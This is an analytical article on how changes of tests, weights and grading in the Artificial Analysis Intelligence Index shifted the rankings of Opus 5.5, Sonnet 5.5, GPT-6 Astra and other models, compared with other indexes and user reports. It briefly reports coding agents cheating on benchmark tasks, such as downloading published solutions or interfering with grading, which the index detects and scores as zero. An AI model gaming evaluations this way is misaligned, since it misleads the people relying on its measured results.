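A customer who wants to save money might do better to lower the effort level on Opus 5.5 than to switch to Sonnet 5.5 and raise the effort. Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored about 51 and probably cost no more than $1.30 per task, since $1.30 is a little over a fifth of what Opus 5 cost at max effort. Sonnet 5.5 at max effort scored five points more but probably cost at least twice as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 and was cheaper than either.

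Other customers want the best result and care little about the cost. The difference between $3 and $6 is trivial next to a consultant's pay for a project like those in AA-Briefcase. For such work, it doesn't matter that a model used extra tokens, as long as the result is better. But a customer who doesn't care about the cost would normally choose Opus 5.5, which scored higher still.

Sonnet 5.5 at max effort is therefore the obvious choice only for a fairly narrow group of people, those whose work resembles the tests on which it may beat Opus 5.5, such as AA-Briefcase, and who have checked that any extra turns it takes don't cancel out its lower token price.

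## The case that the order depends on which tests are counted

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests and reweighted others, both models scored 53, though neither had changed. Artificial Analysis replaced and reweighted tests again in October, and Opus 5.5's lead over Astra shrank from five points to one.

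If two models swap ranks between versions of the index, and the models and their effort settings are unchanged, the cause must be the tests, the weights, the grading or chance. A newly released model that takes a top place might have done so even if the tests had stayed the same.

### Three versions in one week

Version 4.1.1 had nine tests and version 4.3 had ten. The table shows how seven models scored before and after the switch. The later figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 are from version 4.3.2.

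| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 41 | −18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | 42 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 38 | −17 |

Every score fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell the least. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives Opus 5 a score of 63, two points above Astra's at the time, but on version 4.3 Opus 5 was two points behind Astra.

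The switch also affects the first reading of the September ranking, that Sonnet nearly caught up with Opus. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5* puts Sonnet 5 at 55 on version 4.1.1, eight points behind Opus 5. On the newer tests it was 13 points behind. So Sonnet 5.5 nearly closed a gap that the firm's changes had just widened by five points.

Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after it published Astra's score of 61. The update added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that the best models had saturated. The firm said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable during several big launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait. On the new version, Astra rose to second place behind Fable 5.1. On version 4.1.1, it had also trailed Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

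The update put Astra four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, with which it had just been level. Most of that lead can be reconstructed from the results on individual tests:

| Test | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Weight in version 4.2 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 41 percentage points higher | 5% | +2.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 higher | 10% | +0.4 |
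| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 higher | 10% | +0.6 |
| AA-Briefcase (new) | About 85 Elo higher | 15% | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf (new) | 5 higher | 10% | +0.5 |
| GDPval-AA | About 80 Elo lower | 10% | −0.4 |
| τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR | 2 to 3 lower on each | 20% together | −0.5 |

These add up to 3.3 points, of which the two new tests account for only 1.1. Astra already guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.1.1, but 34% of that version came from two agentic tests on which Astra did worse, GDPval-AA and the customer-support test τ³-Banking. Version 4.2 cut their combined share to 15%.

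Version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points to six. Terminal-Bench 4.0 can explain nearly all of the increase, since Astra's advantage on it adds 1.9 points to the lead and the two models had scored close to each other on the older edition.

Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra is harder to explain. Astra scored seven percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on both GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Those two gaps together make up 1.4 index points. The rest probably came from AutomationBench-AA and the lower weights on the older tests.

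### What version 5 measures

The firm introduced version 5 on 27 October. It has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25% of the score.

| Category | Test | Weight | Size | Private | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 tasks | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 Elo |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 tasks | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
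| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks | No | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 tasks | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 tasks | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 tasks | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 problems | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 questions | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 on a scale from −100 to 100 |
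| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 questions | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents. A model has to change the code of a real open-source project, and the test is meant to measure whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. 杨 (2026) explains in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that maintainers want a change to run, stay within its purpose, match the project's style and avoid breaking other features. Automatic tests and a language model with a rubric grade the work instead of maintainers, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

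Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific research tasks that a model carries out in a terminal. HLE-Diamond is the cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. For CritPt, the firm started with the 70 revised physics problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. It also gave the models a Python environment for calculations.

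Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. In early September, it had said that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests, these three and τ³-Banking. All four were out of the index within two months.

The evidence that the firm was helping OpenAI is weak. The firm had been working on version 5 for months, and it halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which OpenAI's models had held the top two places in September. Opus 5.5 also stayed in first place. But the firm could see how the models scored when it chose the weights, and another reasonable choice would have given a different ranking.

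### The same models on both versions

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published two days after the September ranking, reports a near tie between Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Version 5 of the index widened the gaps between their scores. Costs are per task, and Argon's is based on Google's standard prices, without the 50% launch discount.

| Model | Score, version 4.3.2 | Score, version 5 | Cost, version 4.3.2 | Cost, version 5 |
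|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | $5.98 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | $3.26 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | $0.72 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | $3.98 | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol came out too late for the September ranking, so its third place on version 5 is partly the result of a new release. The same model was run on both sets of tests, so the new release does not explain the rise in its score from 52 to 55.

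Argon and Astra had equal index scores in September but were later seven points apart. FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for about a third of that gap. 杨 gives Argon's score on the test as 25.7%, while Astra scored 42%, and at a weight of 15% that difference adds 2.4 index points to the gap. For a customer who does little coding, the two may still be equally capable.

### Why Opus's lead over Astra shrank

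The firm gives both models' results on the four tests that are new to version 5 or heavily revised. They make up half of the index:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Difference in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | Opus ahead by 0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | Astra ahead by 0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | Opus ahead by 0.4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 72% | Astra ahead by up to 1.1 |

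Astra leads by 0.7 points on these four tests, so Opus 5.5 must lead by about 1.7 points on the other half of the index to finish one point ahead. That half consists of AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AA-Omniscience, all of which were already in version 4.3.2. If the models did about equally well on those tests both times, the tests also supplied about 1.7 of the five points by which Opus 5.5 led in September, and the other 3.3 came from the parts that the firm removed or replaced. Changing half of the index would then have turned a 3.3-point lead for Opus 5.5 into a 0.7-point lead for Astra.

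Astra scored 72% on CritPt at high effort, but its overall score of 57 was at max effort. The firm gives 72% as the model's best result, so Astra probably did somewhat worse at max, and CritPt added at most 1.1 points to its lead.

Dropping the easy CritPt problems also helped Astra. If both models had solved all 30, Astra would have scored 84% on the full set of 70 and Opus 5.5 would have scored 78%. Astra's lead would have been about six percentage points instead of 11, worth 0.6 index points instead of 1.1. Leaving out easy questions widens the gap between the models' scores, so the test has more influence on the ranking at the same official weight.

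HLE-Diamond shows the same thing within a single test. Opus 5.5 and Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. Opus 5.5's lead would disappear if the test contained only reasoning questions.

A fairly small change in the weights would also have produced a tie. Opus 5.5 leads by four percentage points on FrontierCode, a coding test, and Astra leads by up to 11 on CritPt, a physics test. Each percentage point of weight moved from FrontierCode to CritPt therefore shifts the total by 0.15 points in Astra's favour, and moving seven would erase Opus 5.5's lead.

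Chance alone could also have put Opus 5.5 first. Version 5 relies heavily on small tests. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%, and CritPt now has only 40 problems. Calculated the same way, the standard error rises from about 1.2 points for version 4.3.2 to about 1.6 for version 5, so a one-point lead is well within it. The gap between the two models changed by four points, or about 2.5 standard errors, so the new tests probably favoured Astra, although the true change could be as small as two points because of rounding.

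### Sonnet 5.5 on version 5

Sonnet 5.5 fell from second place. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top, which implies that Sonnet 5.5 scored no more than 55, at least three points behind Opus 5.5. It was probably still in the top five, because Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places and Sonnet 5.5 did well on the two tests where its results are known. It led AA-Briefcase and tied with Astra for second place on FrontierCode 2.0, with 42%.

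Sonnet 5.5 did less well on science and knowledge. Fable 5.1 came third on HLE-Diamond with 60%, so Sonnet 5.5 was at least eight percentage points behind Opus 5.5. That gap is equivalent to 0.8 index points, more than Sonnet 5.5's deficit on FrontierCode. Opus 5.5 also led AA-Omniscience. Both results support the earlier inference that Opus 5.5's advantage in September came mostly from facts and science, not from long tasks with tools.

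Sonnet 5.5 trailed Opus 5.5 by at least three points at max effort, but by about nine or more at low effort, which matters to customers who run models cheaply. Sonnet 5.5's score on version 5 varied by 29 points between low and max, up from 20 on version 4.3. It therefore scored at most about 26 at low effort, while Opus 5.5 scored 35.

GPT-6.1 Sol's range doubled from 10 points to 20, which puts it level with Opus 5.5 at low effort. Opus 5.5 gained 23 points from low to max, and its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Long agentic tasks probably explain why effort matters more on version 5, since a model that stops early on a coding or research task often gets no credit.

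They also explain much of the higher cost. Opus 5.5 cost 68% more per task than on version 4.3.2, and Astra cost 91% more, although neither model's token prices had changed. Costs still differ greatly between models. Among the ten best models the firm shows, Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96.

### Is the newer ranking better?

Artificial Analysis changed the tests because of saturation and the risk of gaming, and because it wanted tasks closer to real work. Private tests rose from 45% of the index in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5.

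If gaming had distorted the old ranking, models that companies had tuned to public tests should have fallen most on the private ones. At first sight, something like this happened to open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them had been three points behind the leader on version 4.3. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best, and it was 12 points behind. (Moonshot had not yet published its weights.)

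But Kimi trailed the leaders most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. It also came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test, with 67%. Contamination could have raised that score, but it can't explain why Kimi scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science. More likely, Kimi is good at some kinds of terminal work and weak at science, and version 5 gives more weight to science.

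The argument from realism is stronger, at least for programmers, who care more about whether a project would accept a code change than whether a single function runs. For office workers, version 5 is arguably a step back because it drops GDPval-AA, which has tasks from 44 occupations, and gives half of the score to coding and science.

No choice of weights would suit everyone, because the models have different strengths. Six different models rank first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5. Weaker models show this unevenness even more clearly. Raschka's gallery breaks down Mistral Large 4's score of 26 into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. If knowledge work counted for half of the index and the other three categories shared the rest equally, the score would be 31.

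### What research on combined scores adds

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economist's study of AI prices, suggests that the order of models can be stable even when the gaps between them are not. Zhu estimated the quality of models from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to calculate how fast prices were falling for a given quality. When Zhu left out every benchmark with signs of contamination, the ranking barely changed. Its correlation with the original was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But the estimated fall in prices, originally 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49. Zhu concludes that a stable ranking doesn't make statistics that depend on the size of the gaps reliable.

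This is compatible with the reversals in September, because a correlation over a long list depends very little on the order at the top. If the first ten of the 673 entries in the firm's charts were reversed and the rest left alone, the rank correlation with the original order would still be 0.99999. An index can therefore be very reliable for telling strong models from weak ones but unreliable for deciding which of the best five comes first, which is what most readers of the September ranking wanted to know.

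When tests overlap, an average can also count the same trait several times. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between the models. Eight results can thus contain only about three results' worth of information. The number three doesn't apply to the Intelligence Index, because those benchmarks measure safety, but the index may well have the same problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up a quarter of version 5, both test work in a terminal. The research institute Ai2 has released a tool, described in *BenchMIRT*, that finds such overlaps by checking question by question which abilities a benchmark measures.

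### A scale that survives new tests

With version 5, the firm also introduced the Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a common form of the method, the chance of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

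*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance is 73%.

Because the method estimates difficulty separately, a harder set of tests doesn't lower a model's rating the way version 4.3 lowered every score on the Intelligence Index. Two models' ratings can also be compared even if the models took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar method to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses that method for its capabilities index.

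However, the Progress Index can't settle which model was ahead in September. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of "general capability", with a single number for each model. If Astra is better at physics and Opus 5.5 at knowledge questions, their order depends on how many questions of each kind went into the estimate. The index also shows only each model's highest-scoring effort level, which hides the large differences between levels.

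### The ranking since October

Opus 5.5 held first place on version 5 for one day. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's new model at 59 on 28 October. Carbon led four of the nine tests, including HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, but its AA-Briefcase rating of 1,609 was about 200 points below Sonnet 5.5's.

In November the firm regraded all the models on CritPt and called the result version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, scores Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, each one point higher than before. The regrading probably raised both scores, since the firm lists no other change.

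By then newer models had overtaken both. Claude Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Opus 5.5 was fourth. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, five points higher than the Astra in the September ranking, and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older Astra's 57. These changes came from new releases, not new tests. But the choice of tests still mattered when comparing the two Astras, because the new one scored no higher than the old one on the firm's separate index for coding agents.

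## Whether other tests and users agree with the ranking

Measures built differently from the Intelligence Index mostly support Opus 5.5's first place in September. They give much weaker support to Sonnet 5.5's second place, partly because several came out before Sonnet 5.5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks without choosing a weight for each one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the method, which has three main steps:

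1. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and the developers' reports, and expresses each as a number from 0 to 1.
2. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at the same time. The slope is how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.
3. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. There is no maximum.

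A saturated benchmark has little influence on the ratings of the best models. The method avoids hand-picked weights, but the ratings still depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the ECI of three models that were on the Intelligence Index in early September:

| Model | ECI | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | Intelligence Index, version 4.3 |
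|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 61 | 47 |

The ECI agrees better with version 4.3 than with version 4.1.1, on which Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and well behind Fable 5.1. So when Artificial Analysis changed its tests, its ranking moved closer to one it doesn't control, which is some evidence that the change was an improvement, at least for these three models.

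The ECI provides limited evidence because its top scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from August, the older Fable 5 scored 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 169. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is much smaller than that range, so it could be due to chance.

Epoch AI also calculates separate ratings for mathematics and software engineering. Astra's mathematics rating is 170, which means it does as well on those benchmarks as expected for a model with an overall ECI of 170. In software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Artificial Analysis dropped its competition mathematics test in January, so the Intelligence Index may give Astra too little credit for mathematics, its best subject.

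None of these figures are for Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, and the ECI is poorly suited to comparing the two. It leaves out tests scored with Elo ratings, because their results don't fall between 0 and 1. That excludes Sonnet 5.5's best-known result, its Elo rating on AA-Briefcase. The ECI also can't show whether a model scored higher by using more tokens, because it gives each model one rating for all its effort levels. GPT-5.5, for example, is rated 158.6 at both low and xhigh effort.

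On Epoch AI's ECI, Sonnet 4.5 was 2.8 points behind Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 was 2.1 points behind Opus 4.6. Over the same two generations, the gap on the Intelligence Index fell from seven points to two. Sonnet's progress towards Opus in February was therefore much less visible on the ECI, and the same may be true of its progress in September.

### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which combine a model with the software that lets it work on code. It tests Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's models in Claude Code, so the results are closer to what a programmer using those products would get. It reports each combination of model, product and settings separately.

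Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three tests for version 1.5, the version in use in late September:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks, which is also in the Intelligence Index
- DeepSWE v1.1, with 113 long software engineering tasks
- SWE-Atlas-QnA, with 124 questions about how existing code works

The index is the simple average of the three results. Version 1.5 was harder than version 1.4, mainly because it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. The switch came between the firm's first report on Astra, on 3 September, and its revised report six days later. The revised report, by Artificial Analysis (2026), gives most of the version 1.5 figures below:

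| Model | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Cost per task, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 66 | $13.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 62 | $7.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 | About $12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 60 | $10.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 55 | About $6 |

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by four points on the same version of this index, even though Astra's 67 from early September is higher than Opus 5.5's 66 from late September. The new tests also eliminated Fable 5.1's three-point lead over Astra. The firm released eight versions of this index between May and November, so comparing scores from different months is even riskier here than on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 80 in July.

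Opus 5.5's four-point lead over Astra agrees with the September ranking but is not strong evidence for it. If the firm ran each task three times, as it does now, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 2.2 points under Miller's assumption about difficulty. The lead is 1.8 times that, just short of statistical significance. One of the three tests also appears in both indexes, so their results are not fully independent. Opus 5.5 cost 84% more per task than Astra.

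The results also show that a model doesn't always score higher in its own company's product. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Codex, but 59% in the simpler harness that Artificial Analysis uses for the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% in Codex and 40% in the simpler harness. Chance could explain these differences, and so could the Coding Agent Index's rule that an agent scores zero if it cheats. Either way, they are no evidence that the Intelligence Index underrated OpenAI's models by testing them outside Codex.

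### Sonnet 5.5 in Vals AI's tests

Opus 5.5 also came first in Vals AI's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Astra close behind. But Sonnet 5.5 only tied with GPT-6 Sol, after beating it by eight points on the Intelligence Index.

This tie matters to a programmer choosing between the two cheaper models, but it doesn't show how they compare on office work, facts or science. Sonnet 5.5 may really be eight points better across the index's ten tests without being better at easy terminal jobs.

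### What developers say

When Artificial Analysis published Astra's first score, some developers said online that the index didn't match their experience. One found Opus 5 hardly better than Opus 4.8 and worse than Fable 5, although the index ranked Opus 5 above Fable 5. The same developer considered Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost interchangeable, except that Sol was better at finding errors in code.

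Epoch AI's results partly support this developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Epoch AI gave Opus 5 an overall ECI of 159 and Fable 5 161. But the two models tied at 161 in software engineering, so the difference the developer noticed may lie outside coding or may not be real.

In July, Willison also had doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, which led the Coding Agent Index. He had early access to the model and had not so far found it better than Fable at complex coding. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%. OpenAI had just published an audit that estimated about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken, and Willison found the timing amusing. Broken tasks would not by themselves explain why Fable 5 did so much better.

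In September, Willison, an experienced programmer, made GPT-6 Sol his default model in Codex and Opus 5.5 his default in Claude Code, even though the two were ten points apart on the Intelligence Index. His favourite pelican drawing came from Astra at max effort, but he doubts that such drawings are a sensible way to compare companies.

A more systematic comparison also favours Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored higher and worked faster in tests by the site AI Coding Daily. In one set of runs, Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost an average of $0.56 per prompt and GPT-6 Sol cost $0.21. Popular AI recommends GPT-6 Sol for routine coding and Opus 5.5 for difficult jobs where a failed attempt would waste a lot of a person's time. This evidence is useful because the ranking used max effort, which most customers don't use.

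Both comparisons omit Sonnet 5.5 because they appeared three to six days before its release. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol have the same prices only for shorter requests. According to Popular AI, GPT-6 Sol's rates rise for the whole request once its input exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's newer models keep the same rates. A request that reads 900,000 tokens from the cache and generates 20,000 costs $0.66 with GPT-6 Sol, $0.58 with Opus 5.5 and $0.38 with Sonnet 5.5.

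### What user reports can show

Developers can notice things the Intelligence Index barely measures, such as whether a model asks sensible questions, explains its work clearly or changes code it wasn't asked to change. They also use the models on their own projects, at the effort levels they pay for. If many developers independently report the same problem, it is probably real even if no benchmark shows it.

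But a single developer's impression is a poor way to rank two close models. If one model does better than another on 60% of tasks and a developer tries both on 20, there is about a one in eight chance that the worse model does better on most of them. Developers also know which model they are using, so its price and reputation can influence their judgement. People who disagree with a ranking also have more reason to post about it than people who agree.

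Arena, a website where users compare models, avoids some of these problems. A user enters a prompt and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and Arena calculates ratings from the votes. Because the models are unnamed, their reputations are less likely to affect the votes. Arena also covers conversation, which the Intelligence Index leaves out. However, voters can prefer an answer because it is well formatted or pleasant to read, and they often can't tell whether it is correct. Arena ratings are therefore better evidence of what people like than of which model would finish a week's consulting work.

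Epoch AI also tested models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they topped the ECI at the time and held the first two places on the Intelligence Index in November. The two indexes therefore agreed on which models were best, but a high rank on them didn't mean a model could do the job. Similarly, Opus 5.5's top score of 58 in the September ranking doesn't mean it could do 58% of a person's work.

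### Early access and investors

Artificial Analysis has worked with both companies at the top of the September ranking. It ran early tests of GPT-5.6 for OpenAI. It also helped Anthropic evaluate Sonnet 5 before the model's release in June, as it disclosed in its report on Sonnet 5. It probably had early access to Sonnet 5.5 too, because it published that model's score on release day.

Early testing creates a risk even if the firm is fair, because a company that learns its score before launch could adjust the model or release a different version, even without seeing the questions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* warns that researchers may unintentionally tune their models to particular tests. Private tests make such tuning harder but can't prevent it.

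The firm's published results suggest that early access hasn't stopped it from reporting unflattering findings. It said in the headline of its Sonnet 5 report that the model cost more per task. In its first report on Astra, it rated OpenAI's new flagship level with the model it replaced. When it announced Sonnet 5.5's score, it mentioned the record token use in the same sentence.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng is an investor in the firm. The article about the January update, published on the website of his education company, DeepLearning.AI, discloses the investment and calls the index an important measuring stick for language models. That praise is a little less reliable because Ng benefits if more people use the index. His investment is less of a problem than one from a company the firm ranks would be, but readers could better judge the firm's independence if they knew all its investors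 and how much of its income came from AI companies.

### Tests from companies with something to sell

Three of the ten tests in the September ranking, together worth 25% of the score, depended on outside companies with a commercial interest in AI. OpenAI supplied the dataset for GDPval-AA, Surge AI created GDP.pdf, and Zapier worked with Artificial Analysis on the private version of AutomationBench.

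OpenAI's interest is the most direct, since its own models are in the ranking. But any bias towards OpenAI in the dataset is hard to see in Astra's results. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped when it could still have improved its documents.

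Zapier and Surge AI don't compete for first place in the ranking, but they gain publicity from a well-known test. Zapier also has a reason to choose tasks for AutomationBench that resemble its own product, which could make the test less representative of office work without favouring Anthropic or OpenAI.

The Coding Agent Index has a clearer conflict of interest. Since October, one of its three tests has come from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Artificial Analysis also compares Devin's command-line version with other coding products. Cognition could have an advantage on a test it designed, even though Artificial Analysis runs it and the tasks are secret.

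Models from the ranked companies also act as judges in the Coding Agent Index. In September, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers on SWE-Atlas-QnA. A bias towards Claude could explain Opus 5.5's whole four-point lead over Astra only if it added 12 percentage points to the difference on that test, which seems unlikely but possible. In the current version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades that test and Claude models check the other two for cheating, so an Anthropic model can reduce the score for an OpenAI model's successful attempt to zero.

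### The firm's safeguards

Outsiders can check much of the work, which is the best protection against bias. Artificial Analysis publishes its methods, the results on individual tests and a history of its changes. Anyone can run the public tests, as Vals AI did with an older Terminal-Bench, and look for large differences. Version 5 raised the private share of the index to 60%. Private tests protect against contamination and make the results harder to game, but outsiders can't check them in the same way, so readers now have to trust the firm more.

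For coding agents, the firm also reports how often a model refused a task for safety reasons and how often it cheated, for example by downloading a published solution. An agent may look up documentation or search the web, but it gets no credit for a task if it finds the answer there. Customers can use the refusal figures to judge how much safeguards might have lowered a score such as Opus 5.5's. If safeguards blocked 2% of a model's attempts, for instance, they can't have lowered its score by more than two points.

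The firm also adopts corrections when a test turns out to be wrong. Terminal-Bench 4.1 fixed checks that had rejected correct solutions, and it runs the agent's code in a separate process so the code can't interfere with grading.

### The defence of a single number

Artificial Analysis says its combined coding score is useful for quick comparisons but should be read alongside the results of each test, because two agents with similar totals can have different strengths. It adds that a higher score doesn't make an agent the best choice for every kind of work.

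Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its own index, the ECI. It compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a general ability behind many skills. On this view, the total is more than an average, because a model that does well on one hard test will usually do well on others. Epoch AI accepts that a specialized model may get a low rating despite being very good in its field.

Neither argument helps much with a choice between Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Astra, whose totals are so close.
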